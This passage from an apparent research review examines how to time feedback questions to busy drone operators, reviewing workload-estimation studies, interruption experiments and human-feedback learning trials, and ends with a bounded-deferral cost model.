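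Measuring workload with EEG is also harder in people the model wasn't trained on. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep-learning methods, calls this a fundamental challenge. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) uses patterns of brain activity that different people share under the same load. In tests on people left out of training, including a group of air traffic controllers, it improved on earlier methods by about 5% on average, which is progress but not enough to solve the problem.

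Results from factory-style work are similar. In *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Yang and Deng (2026) had 24 people guide a robot arm along a path, and estimated workload from forces, movement and skin conductance. In tests on people whose data wasn't used to build the estimate, it had a correlation of 0.31 with pupil size over 30-second blocks. The correlation was positive for 23 of the 24 people, but it was low enough to leave most of the variation unexplained, and pupil size is an imperfect measure of workload. In *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a camera to track where ten people looked and what their hands did as they assembled a gearbox. The results were related to heart signals in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues describe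 their output as a behavioural proxy, not a direct measure of workload.

Estimating workload on new tasks is harder still, and researchers rarely test it. All the accuracy figures above come from tests on the same kind of task as the training data. Bhagat Smith and Adams (2024), in *Workload Estimation for Unknown Tasks*, explain that a different task shifts the balance between thinking, looking, speaking and moving, which changes what each body signal means. An estimator trained on drone searches might fail when the same operator switches to inspecting power lines. Some methods reach 80% accuracy across tasks, which they use as the minimum for reliable detection, but only when distinguishing high from low workload.

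### Trust, workload and awareness together

An operator with a low workload isn't necessarily free to answer. They may trust the drones so much that they have stopped checking them and lost track of what is going on. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate trust, workload and situation awareness together.

Researchers often report a score called Q², which is 0 if the model does no better than always guessing the average and 1 if its predictions are perfect. Richardson, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic*, recorded heart, breathing, skin and eye signals from ten people supervising a simulated life-support system. For people whose data were not used to fit the model, Q² was 0.58 for trust, 0.45 for workload and 0.79 for awareness. But the researchers had used everyone's data, including theirs, to choose the model's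 signals, which tends to inflate the scores.

Physiological signals predicted awareness much less well in a stricter test. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, stopped a flight simulation at intervals and asked 31 people questions with right and wrong answers. Q² was 0.14 for noticing what was there, zero for understanding it, 0.26 for predicting what would happen next and 0.36 overall. Richardson and colleagues had asked people to rate their own awareness, so the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. The stricter measure matters more for deciding when to ask a question, because people don't know when they have missed something.

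Estimates can also become less accurate when a system adapts to them. Huertas (2025), in *Real-time Cognitive State Estimates Modeling Using Embedded Measures for Adaptive Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports that a system built by the same laboratory, which adapted to live estimates, had limited accuracy. A possible reason is that its training data came from people using a system that never adapted. With data from 24 people across both kinds of system, a model based on how people interacted with the system had an average error of 8.75 points for trust, compared with 18.19 for always guessing the middle of the scale. Feedback questions might also reduce accuracy, because they change where operators look and what they click. Developers should therefore train the estimator on sessions that include questions.

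### Robots that adapted to workload

*Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, by Aygun, Fu and colleagues, reports an experiment at Tufts University that tested whether acting on a live workload estimate helps. Pairs of people worked with two robots in a virtual space station where power tubes kept failing. For each repair, a person had to switch the tube off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it back on. Meanwhile, the people had to mark rock formations on a map from spoken reports.

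Light affects pupil size more than effort does, so the researchers first showed each person a screen that brightened in steps from black to white, and fitted a curve to the pupil's response. During the experiment they subtracted the effect of light predicted by this curve. They smoothed and squared what remained, and set each person's threshold at two standard deviations above the average in a five-minute practice session. If the signal peaked above the threshold within a 30-second window, the program classed that person's workload as high.

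Normally the robots patrolled the station and announced only which wing had a broken tube. When either person's workload was high, a robot that found a broken tube gave the tube's exact location, waited beside it and reminded the people about it, so the robot stopped looking for other broken tubes. Each pair did one ten-minute session with robots that adapted in this way and one with robots that didn't, in varying order.

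| Average per session | Not adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final station health | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Correct map markings | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and large, at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the variation that the statistical models left unexplained. The difference in map markings was not significant. The researchers ran 24 pairs but analysed only 13. They lost eight to technical faults. They excluded another three because the workload estimate never crossed the threshold and so the robots never adapted, though a working system would have to serve such people too.

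The experiment doesn't show that tracking workload caused the improvement. The adaptive robots were in helping mode 80% of the time, so the pairs may have benefited just from hearing which tube was broken. Aygun and colleagues argue that robots that always helped would have done worse, because they would have missed new failures, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test robots that switched modes at random, which would have shown whether the timing mattered.

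Using the same signal to time requests for feedback would have left about two minutes in each ten-minute session for questions. Errors would also have a different effect, because a program that wrongly classifies an operator as free interrupts them at a bad moment, whereas a Tufts robot that wrongly classified someone as busy gave them unneeded help.

### The answer time as a probe

Feedback questions are a secondary task, so the time an operator takes to answer could show how busy they are, with no extra sensor. The Navy missile experiment behind the 70% utilisation limit measured workload this way. The simulation sent participants chat messages with questions such as how many targets they had destroyed (Cummings, 2004, *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*). Participants took longer to answer when redirecting missiles than when only monitoring them, and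 longer when they had more missiles.

But many participants fixated on the chat, answering every message before dealing with urgent missiles, despite repeated instructions to treat the chat as the least important task. Those who were still answering chat messages ten seconds after an urgent alert tended to perform worse overall (a correlation of −0.29). A program that took quick answers as a sign of spare capacity would have wrongly sent these people more questions.

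A slow answer is also ambiguous, because the operator may be busy or the question may be hard. Two nearly equal search patterns take longer to compare even for an idle operator, and some learning methods use this delay as evidence of a weak preference. When Josefsson and colleagues timed three controllers' answers to seven kinds of question, the controllers usually took longer when they handled two airports instead of one, but two of them answered some kinds faster. With so few controllers this could be chance, but it shows that a higher task load need not slow every answer.

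The Situation Present Assessment Method, which researchers use with air traffic controllers, measures two response times instead of one. A prompt first asks whether the controller is ready, and the question appears only after they accept. The time to accept mainly reflects workload, and the time to answer mainly reflects awareness of the situation. The question's difficulty can't affect the time to accept, because the controller hasn't seen the question yet.

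Suppose a drone operator takes 3 seconds on average to accept a prompt when free and 12 seconds when busy, with exponentially distributed times, and is busy 60% of the time. These figures are invented. If the prompt has gone unanswered for *t* seconds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of busy to free = (0.6 / 0.4) × exp(−t/12) / exp(−t/3) = 1.5 × exp(t/4)

After 5 seconds of silence, the probability that the operator is busy is 84%, and after 10 seconds it is 95%. The program can then withdraw the question before the operator has spent any time on it. If the operator accepts after one second, the probability that they are busy falls only to 32%, because busy people sometimes respond quickly. Silence can also mean the operator has not seen the prompt or has decided to ignore such prompts.

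Measuring workload from answer times works best when questions are similar, the operator treats them as optional, and the program compares each time with that operator's usual time. One question a minute gives only one reading a minute. Asking more often just to measure workload could add to it, though the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques* (Pierce, Strybel and Vu, 2008) found that answer times predicted performance in a simple air traffic simulation better than answer accuracy did. It also found that performance declined when people had to answer questions during the task. By contrast, CSULB's *Online Tools of Situation Awareness* cites a 2012 experiment in which questions had no apparent effect on student controllers' awareness.

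### How accurate and how fast?

The accuracy needed depends on how often the operator is free. If the program asked the drone operator questions at random, 60% of them would arrive when the operator was busy. Now consider a program that asks only when it classes the operator as free, and is equally accurate for busy and free moments. At 65% accuracy, 45% of its questions would still reach a busy operator, and at 80%, the minimum that Bhagat Smith and Adams use, 27% would. Getting this below 5% would take about 97% accuracy, which none of the estimators above has shown on new people.

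A program can do better by asking only when the operator is very likely to be free, because it doesn't need to use every free moment. If it detected only 30% of free moments but misclassified 1% of busy moments as free, about 5% of its questions would reach a busy operator, and it would still have about seven minutes an hour for questions. Developers should therefore pay most attention to how often the estimator classifies a busy operator as free, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

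Delay matters as much, because the situation may have changed since the data were collected, even if the estimate was perfect then. In the drone search, a new request arrives every 40 seconds on average, and a question takes 16 seconds including recovery. The table gives the chance that no drone request has arrived since the data were collected, if requests arrive at random.

| Age of the estimate | No request before the question appears | No request before the operator recovers |
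|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 67% |
| 5 seconds | 88% | 59% |
| 15 seconds | 69% | 46% |
| 30 seconds | 47% | 32% |

An average over the past minute in effect describes the situation 30 seconds ago. That is too old to time a single question in this search, which would need an estimate no more than about five seconds old. On a calmer mission with one request every ten minutes, a 30-second delay would hardly matter.

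In the drone search, the console is a better guide than any body sensor for timing questions, because it registers at once when a drone needs a decision, even if the operator hasn't noticed. Slower workload estimates could still help set how often to ask, for instance by halving the number of questions when an operator's workload has seemed high for ten minutes. Such an estimate could be less accurate than one that decides when to interrupt, because a mistake would mean losing some feedback or asking a few extra questions during a busy spell.

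## What happens when people work and give feedback at the same time?

Researchers who study reward learning rarely check whether giving feedback interferes with people's other work. In their review of 20 studies, Coroiu and colleagues list eight that counted pieces of feedback and five that measured workload, but only two that measured how well people did their main task. The share of studies that measured main-task performance is probably lower across the whole field, because the review left out studies that measured only the robot. A few experiments gave people two jobs at once, and they are the best evidence on how much giving feedback would interfere with a drone operator's work and how useful that feedback would be.

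### Prompted and volunteered feedback

Coroiu and colleagues ran a crate-sorting experiment in virtual reality with 44 participants, all from their own institute. A humanoid robot brought participants crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, often crossing paths with two other robots. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For one group, the question appeared after every third crate that reached the belt, while the other group could open it at any time with a button. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

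| Average per person | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings given | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of ratings that were positive | 0.93 | 0.78 |

These averages imply that the volunteers gave roughly 25 thumbs-down ratings in total and the prompted group roughly 15, even though the volunteers answered far less often.

The researchers conclude that prompting produced more feedback "without additional human effort", but the evidence that effort did not increase is weak. The estimated difference in workload was −0.15, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, under the statistical model) from −0.78 to 0.48. The units appear to be standard deviations, so the data are compatible with a fairly large difference in either direction. Participants also rated their workload only once, for the whole session, and nine quick answers might barely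 affect that rating. The time per answer did not clearly differ between the groups, so the prompted group probably spent about 1.8 times as long answering in total.

The researchers did not report how many crates people sorted, so it is unknown whether the sorting suffered. They could easily have compared the groups, because the simulation had to count deliveries to time the prompts. Nine prompts imply about 28 deliveries per person in the prompted group, and the same figure for the volunteers would have given at least a rough idea of how much giving feedback affected the sorting.

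After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Among those who volunteered feedback, feeling safer by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. Among those who were prompted for it, the factor was 1.07, so their ratings were almost unrelated to how safe they felt. Coroiu and colleagues infer that volunteered feedback captures perceived safety better, and that the timing of feedback affects its quality.

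The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks. Its interval runs from 0.13 to 1.9 on the model's log-odds scale, and making the lower half about 15% wider would include zero. The interval is probably too narrow, because the model treats all of one person's answers as independent, even though some people give a thumbs-up more readily than others. The influence may also run the other way, from the feedback to the questionnaire answers. Someone who has gone out of their way to press thumbs-down three times may remember this when asked how safe they felt.

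The difference, if it is real, may be due to how these prompts were timed and worded. They appeared just after a delivery, when the robot had done something useful. The word "sufficient" also encouraged a yes, because the robots stopped automatically within one metre of anyone and so never collided. The researchers acknowledge both problems. In addition, 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, which left little variation that could have tracked anyone's feelings. A neutral question right after a close pass might have worked as well as volunteered feedback.

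The movement logs allow a check that doesn't depend on the questionnaire. For each rating, the researchers calculated how close the robot had come to hitting the participant in the previous five seconds, using one divided by the time to collision. As the threat rose, prompted ratings became slightly more negative (a slope of −0.11), as expected, while volunteered ratings hardly changed (+0.05). The researchers describe volunteered feedback as more sensitive to safety violations. These estimates suggest the opposite, though both slopes are small enough to be due to chance. The calculation would also miss a near-collision if the participant took more than five seconds to finish a movement and reach for the button.

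Finally, the researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback and didn't report which group they belonged to. They were more likely to be volunteers, since volunteers didn't have to answer. Leaving them out makes volunteering look better than it would on a real shift, where the system learns nothing from an operator who never presses the button.

### The cost of choosing for oneself

Volunteering feedback looks less attractive in an experiment that did measure performance on the main task. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) asked 12 people to copy lists of eight-letter words by hand while a robot arm at another table learned to sort four cups by colour. The robot made twelve moves in each round, and each took a little over a minute. To give feedback, participants had to walk over, watch a move and click "Good" or "Bad".

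Everyone did three rounds, in varying order. In one, they chose when to go to the robot. In another, the robot called them for every third move. In the other, it called them only when it had no approved move for the current arrangement of cups, and it left at least two moves between calls.

| Who decided when to give feedback | Words copied | Moves rated, out of 12 | Words copied per unrated move |
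|---|---|---|---|
| The robot, when it was unsure | 136 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| The robot, every third move | 120 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| The participant | 77 | 5.8 | 12.4 |

The differences in words copied and moves rated were all statistically significant. The last column, calculated here from the averages, shows how many words people copied per unrated move. When the robot decided, they copied about 15, whichever rule it followed, so giving feedback reduced their copying almost entirely through the time they spent at the robot. When people decided for themselves, they spent more time at the robot and also copied about a sixth fewer words per unrated move.

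This second loss has several possible causes. People may have spent time wondering when to go, or kept glancing over their shoulders. The robot also checked whether anyone was there only at the start of each move, so a person who arrived halfway through one had to wait for the next. Better software could remove that delay, but people would still have to keep two jobs in mind.

The extra feedback brought no visible benefit. When the researchers continued each robot's training in simulation from where the participant had left off, the three arrangements did equally well. They attributed this to the short rounds, and twelve moves are too few to show much. They had also partly trained the robot beforehand, stopping at a stage where the selective method already asks fewer questions than the fixed schedule. In a longer simulation with a computer program as the teacher, the selective robot asked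 for attention on 19 moves on average, compared with 185 for the fixed schedule, and still learned faster. The reduction with real people was much smaller, from four ratings to three.

Volunteers gave less feedback than prompted people in the crate experiment, but more here. The designers chose how often to prompt in both experiments, so we can't infer from either ranking how much feedback volunteers generally give. In both experiments, however, the amount of feedback varied more among volunteers. The number of ratings per person had a standard deviation of 2.4 among volunteers in virtual reality and 2.1 among volunteers here, but less than 1 under every form of prompting. Developers who rely on volunteers therefore can't easily predict how much feedback they will get from a shift, or how much other work it will displace.

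Copying words is also an unusually easy main task to interrupt. The words stayed where they were while the participant was away, and the robot called for feedback and then waited for them to arrive. In the drone search, a warm patch may have moved by the time the operator gets back to it, and a drone can't always hover until someone is ready to watch. The experiment shows how feedback displaces work, but it provides little evidence about the risk of missing something urgent.

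### Showing people what the robot knows

People may give more feedback than necessary because they can't tell what the robot has already learned. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier et al., 2021) tested a remedy with people who divided their time between a distracting task and correcting a robot arm. A headset showed the paths the robot inferred the person might want and made the more likely ones stand out. When the robot's estimate was uncertain, a wristband squeezed and vibrated to suggest which direction of correction would help most.

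With the headset and wristband together, people spent less time on the robot than with either alone, and the robot needed fewer corrections to infer what they wanted. They also stopped teaching once it had inferred this correctly. The wristband mattered because a display helps only while someone is looking at it. However, the robot only had to choose among a few known goals, so what it had learned was far easier to display than a reward model for searching a hillside would be.

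*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with computer-use agents, which are programs that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. A small window summarised the agent's progress and changed from green through yellow and orange to red as errors accumulated. The agent paused when the window turned red. When people returned to the agent, they saw a short replay of what it had done.

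People did better overall with this system than with text updates in a chat or a side window. The improvement came from the spreadsheet task, where they noticed errors in time to intervene. The agent did not learn from these interventions, so the experiment tested supervision and not reward learning. But a learning system could have used each intervention as a correction, and people intervened without doing visibly worse at arithmetic, their main task.

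### Feedback that stops when the work picks up

None of these experiments compares doing both jobs with doing each one alone. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), an earlier study, makes that comparison. Thirteen people watched a simulated humanoid robot whose right arm bent and straightened in a fixed rhythm. The robot was learning to make its left arm do the same. Participants wore a band on the right forearm that picked up muscle signals. They had to flex their wrist whenever the robot's right arm bent and relax it when the arm straightened. The robot used these signals to decide how to move its left arm. Participants pressed keys with their other hand to reward or punish the robot.

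Each person did three runs of about five minutes. They gave only control signals in one, only feedback in another (with a computer supplying the control signals), and both in the third. The arm moved every 12 seconds. When it did, people doing both jobs turned their attention to their wrist and gave noticeably less feedback for about a second and a half.

This dip matters more than its length suggests, because the robot most needed feedback on whether it was following correctly when the arm moved. A reward model trained on such data would learn mostly about a robot holding still. The equivalent in the drone search would be an operator who rates long, uneventful sweeps but has no time to rate how a drone behaves around a possible sighting.

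Competition between the tasks is only one possible explanation for the dip in feedback. Mathewson and Pilarski suggest that people wait for the robot to settle before they judge it, which they might do even without a second task. The plots show sparser feedback when people had both tasks, so the second task probably contributed, but the researchers did not test the size of the dip separately.

Mathewson and Pilarski write in their abstract that people gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot. Individual results lean that way, but the difference in total counts was not statistically significant. The difference in the accuracy of the control signals was not significant either, and from this they conclude that people can give feedback without sacrificing control. They treat one non-significant difference as a decrease and the other as no change, which is inconsistent. With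 only 13 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on either measure.

Some details suggest that giving feedback made people's control worse. The signals varied more when people had both jobs, some people's robots learned less well, and several participants said that concentrating on both was difficult. The robot's average accuracy was about the same in all three runs, but this is weak evidence that the two jobs didn't interfere, because the program also rewarded the robot automatically for matching the other arm. The robot could therefore learn without human feedback, and lost ratings would do little harm. The number of ratings again depended heavily on the person, with some giving more than 400 in five minutes and others far fewer.

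### Trainers with no other job

In defence laboratories' best-known experiments on human-guided learning, the trainers had no other work to do. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a project of Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory, 50 people trained programs to play bowling, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent at hide-and-seek. Their only instruction was to assess how well the program was doing. They moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale, which gave the program a rating at every step. *CREW* (2024), which describes the software platform, reports that each person's session lasted about 40 minutes without interruptions.

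Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same learning method without a human. During that time, a second program learned to imitate the person's ratings, and it then replaced the person as trainer for another ten minutes. Both results are promising for busy operators because they suggest that a short period of attention can help a lot.

The method depends on undivided attention, though. Zhang and colleagues matched each rating with the behaviour that prompted it by assuming a fixed reaction time of one second in the two maze games and two seconds in bowling. An operator who turned to another drone for 24 seconds would break this assumption. Worse, a pointer left at "good" keeps recording "good" while nobody is looking. In the drone search, where requests occupy the operator 60% of the time, up to 60% of the ratings could be stale, and the imitating program would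 learn from them. A version for operators on duty would at least need a way to detect when to ignore the pointer.

The people who scored highest on tests of spatial reasoning and reaction speed trained better programs. Quick reactions helped especially in hide-and-seek, probably because the behaviour changed fast and quicker ratings came closer in time to the behaviour they rated. A second task slows reactions, so it might well make everyone a worse trainer, but the experiment did not test this.

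In an earlier Army project, described in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), four people taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. They first flew some landings themselves, then watched the drone try and took over with a joystick when it went wrong. These are the first two stages of the plan in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018), in which the trainer moves from demonstrating to intervening and then to critiquing.

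After 20 landings, drones trained this way succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 76% for drones trained on demonstrations alone. They also needed 38% less data from the human, which at the recording rate of 10.5 samples a second means about two and a half minutes at the controls instead of four. But the trainer still had to watch every landing, ready to take over. Goecks and colleagues list this constant supervision as a limitation and propose that the drone stop and ask for help when its confidence is low.

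The Navy-funded project behind the word-copying experiment started from the opposite assumption, that a teacher will often be absent. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018), a robot learned to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. While someone was watching, it tried new moves about half the time. When left alone, it kept to moves the person had approved, wherever it knew any. In a simulation where the teacher was present a fifth of the time, this robot earned 44% more reward than one that ignored whether anyone was watching. In a trial with ten people, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

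Participants in that trial filled in a survey behind a curtain during the breaks, so they never did both jobs at once. The same idea could still suit the drone search. Drones could fly approved patterns while the operator is busy and try new ones only when the operator is looking. The program would need a way to determine when the operator is looking, whereas the researchers in the trial had fixed the periods of attention in advance.

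## When should the system interrupt with a question?

Suppose one of the four drones has just made a single quick pass over a ravine, and the developers want to ask the operator whether a slower double pass would have been better. The program could ask at once, wait until the operator seems free, or leave a marker on the map that the operator can open later. The best choice depends on how much an interruption would harm the operator's main task and how quickly the answer loses value with delay.

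### From the alert back to the map

*The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) describes a model of interruptions that Latorella developed from research on airline flight decks. In this model, the person detects the alert, interprets it, fits the new task in with the current one, and then resumes the current one. The third stage includes switching to the question and answering it.

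A question may go unanswered because the operator doesn't notice the alert, doesn't understand it, or understands it and decides not to respond. The log looks the same in all three cases, so a program shouldn't treat silence as evidence that the operator likes both search patterns equally. Operators who do answer may stop their current task immediately or first decide when best to fit the question in.

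Latorella tested airline pilots in a simulator resembling a Boeing 747. When instructions from air traffic control interrupted the pilots during descent and approach, the procedures they were carrying out were about 53% more likely to contain errors, and they failed to tune the radio to the tower's frequency about 14% more often. Following a controller's instruction takes more work than clicking "A" or "B", so a feedback question would probably disrupt a pilot less. But there would also be far less reason to interrupt the pilot for it.

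Much of the disruption comes when the person returns to the main task. Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain this with a theory of memory in which each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal guides what a person does next. During an interruption, the old goal fades and the new one takes over. To resume, the person needs a cue that revives the old goal, such as a half-drawn route on the map.

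The resumption lag measures how long this takes. In *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), 96 students planned missions for simulated tanks and were interrupted by a radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. The first click after an interruption took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks at other times. The earlier queueing example assumed a lag of 10 seconds, which brought the drone operator's utilisation to 87% with one question a minute. A lag of 3.8 seconds would bring it to 76%. However, the measured lag ends at the first click, and people can click before they have fully caught up.

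A short interruption can also make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeated a seven-step procedure whose order spelled UNRAVEL, and occasionally had to stop to type a few characters. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they skipped or repeated steps, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it, but neither increased mistakes within a step. A six-second comparison could therefore make an operator miss a step when rerouting a drone, even if they perform the other steps correctly.

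Longer interruptions are generally worse. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. Drones also keep flying while their operator is interrupted. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021) studied a similar situation by asking 110 people to follow five target dots among twelve moving ones. On some trials, arithmetic problems hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving. When the dots reappeared, they all looked the same, and participants had to pick out the targets.

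People found fewer targets and took longer to resume after longer interruptions. After a 30-second interruption, they identified an average of 2.53 of the five targets, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing. An operator would do better because drones on a map have labels, but would still have to check where each drone had gone and what it had found. After the two longer interruptions, people who were quick at visual search resumed faster, while better working memory had no clear effect. This suggests that highlighting what has changed on the map would help an operator more than a reminder of how it looked before.

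A warning before the question might also help operators resume their task. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed a puzzle faster if they had a moment to prepare for the interruption, but more slowly if the visual cues had changed by the time they returned. In Altmann and Trafton's tank experiments, people who could see the task during an eight-second warning resumed faster than people whose screen went blank, but seeing the task made no difference when the warning lasted two or four seconds. The evidence for any particular length is weak, because the effect did not vary significantly between warning lengths. An eight-second warning would also last longer than the question itself.

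### Four ways to deliver the question

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguishes four ways to decide when an interruption reaches someone. The table applies them to the question about the ravine.

| Method | When the operator gets the question | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as the drone finishes its pass | The operator may be halfway through rerouting another drone |
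| Negotiated | A marker appears beside the drone, and the operator opens it when ready | The operator may never open it |
| Mediated | The program holds the question until the operator seems free | The program may misjudge the moment |
| Scheduled | With other questions, every ten minutes | The operator has forgotten the pass, and a batch takes longer to answer |

McFarlane compared the methods in an experiment with 36 people. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in three different places, to reach safety. The interrupting task showed a coloured shape, and players had to choose which of two others matched it, sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 matching tasks arrived. The matching task hid the game completely,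 but the game continued while it was hidden.

In the immediate version, the matching task appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated version, a 0.15-second flash signaled that a task was due, and players pressed keys to open or hide it. The mediated version held tasks back while many diplomats were in the air, unless too many tasks had piled up. The scheduled version switched to the waiting tasks every 25 seconds. Methods listed together in the table did not differ significantly.

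| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Matching tasks completed | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Promptness of matching | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Speed once the matching task was visible | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Number of wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
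| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane recommends negotiation in general, and immediate interruption where small delays matter. The case for negotiation seems even stronger for feedback questions, because a search for a missing person matters more than the developers' questions, whereas McFarlane told players that both tasks were equally important. The drawback is that some questions would go unanswered, as some matching tasks did. In the word-copying experiment, people got less done when they decided for themselves when to visit the robot. This seems to count against negotiation, but those people had no signal for when a visit would be useful, while McFarlane's players saw a flash for every task.

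The results for wrong matches suggest that people answer less accurately when a question catches them unprepared, which matters for feedback quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because players completed more matches in the immediate version and so had more chances to get one wrong. As a share of attempted matches, errors in the immediate version were significantly higher only when compared with the scheduled version.

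Scheduling did badly in the game partly because the batches were large. About seven matching tasks arrived every 25 seconds, and players had to finish them all before they could see the game again. A schedule with one short question at a time would do less harm. Mediation was also disappointing, since players did not save significantly more diplomats with it than with immediate interruption. McFarlane's program counted only the diplomats already in the air, so it could interrupt just before several more jumped. A program that watches for open drone requests has the same weakness.

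McFarlane also noticed that players used the negotiated version in different ways. Some did a single matching task during a gap in the game, then went straight back to playing. Others let tasks pile up and then worked through the whole queue, apparently because the next task appeared as soon as they finished one and they felt responsible for it. A drone console should therefore return the operator to the map after each answer, without showing the next question.

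Although 17 of the 36 players liked negotiation best, five liked it least. Players tended to perform best in the game with the method they preferred, so letting operators choose may be worthwhile. However, the players gave their preferences after playing, and may have preferred a method because they had done well with it.

### Weighing interruption against delay

The basic rule for a program that chooses when to interrupt is to do so only when the expected harm from interrupting now is smaller than the expected loss from waiting. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* develops a version for people who are busy now but will probably be free soon. Under bounded deferral, a message waits until the person is free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first.

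To find the best limit, suppose that interrupting a busy operator costs c, that interrupting a free one costs nothing, and that a delay of t seconds reduces the value of the answer by f(t). If a busy operator has the same chance of becoming free in every second, λ, the probability of still being busy after t seconds is exp(−λt). The expected cost of setting the limit at t is then

W(t) = (c + f(t)) exp(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ λ exp(−λs) f(s) ds

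The first term covers an operator who is still busy at the limit, so that the program both interrupts and loses value through the delay. The second covers an operator who becomes free earlier, at time s, in which case only the delay costs anything. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f′(t) = λc

Waiting one more second loses f′(t) in value but has a probability of about λ of avoiding the loss c from an interruption. The program should therefore wait while f′(t) is less than λc. If the two are equal at more than one time, or never, the program must compare the losses from waiting until any such time, asking at once, and waiting indefinitely.

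In an invented example for the ravine question, interrupting a busy operator subtracts 4 points (c = 4) and a fresh answer is worth 10. A busy operator becomes free after 40 seconds on average, so λ = 1/40 and λc = 0.1 points per second. The answer loses no value for the first 30 seconds, while the drone is still near the ravine. After that, the operator's memory of the pass fades, and the answer loses 0.2 points per second until it is worthless at 80 seconds. The best limit is 30 seconds, because that is when the loss rate rises above 0.1. The last column shows the same calculation for a less important question, whose answer is worth 3 points and loses 0.06 points per second over the same period.

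| Policy | Expected cost if the answer is worth 10 | Expected cost if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait up to 30 seconds, then interrupt | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ask only if the operator becomes free, and drop the question after 80 seconds | 2.7 | 0.8 |

For the less important question, the best policy never interrupts a busy operator. This holds whenever losing the answer would do less harm than interrupting to get it. Most feedback questions probably belong in this group, because their answers mainly help later missions. If so, the program should withdraw them when their time limit passes. The case for waiting is even stronger if the program can save them for a review after the mission.

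The 40-second figure is close to what Achloptas and Horvitz found among 113 office workers at Microsoft. Each worker had defined "busy" by the software in use and whether there was a conversation in the office. Over three days, 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. But the average can vary widely between people. In an earlier study of two workers who labelled videos of themselves, highly busy spells averaged 21 seconds for a manager and 202 seconds for a software developer. A program for drone operators would therefore need to estimate λ for each operator, and probably for each phase of the mission.

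The formula also assumes that the program knows when the operator is free, which the workload estimators described earlier can't reliably establish. And some jobs have hardly any free moments. McFarlane and Latorella report that during a 1996 exercise, the operators on US Navy ships who identified aircraft received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About 90% of alerts took 5 to 10 seconds to deal with, and the rest took 30 to 60 seconds. If each alert took the midpoint of its range, alerts alone would have kept an operator busy 98% of the time, so no choice of timing could have made room for feedback questions.

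### Breaks between subtasks

The system can sometimes find a good moment to ask without estimating workload, because tasks have natural breakpoints that the console can detect directly. One example is when the operator has sent a drone on its new route and hasn't yet opened another request. Memory theory also suggests that these are good moments, because someone who has just finished a subtask has less to remember.

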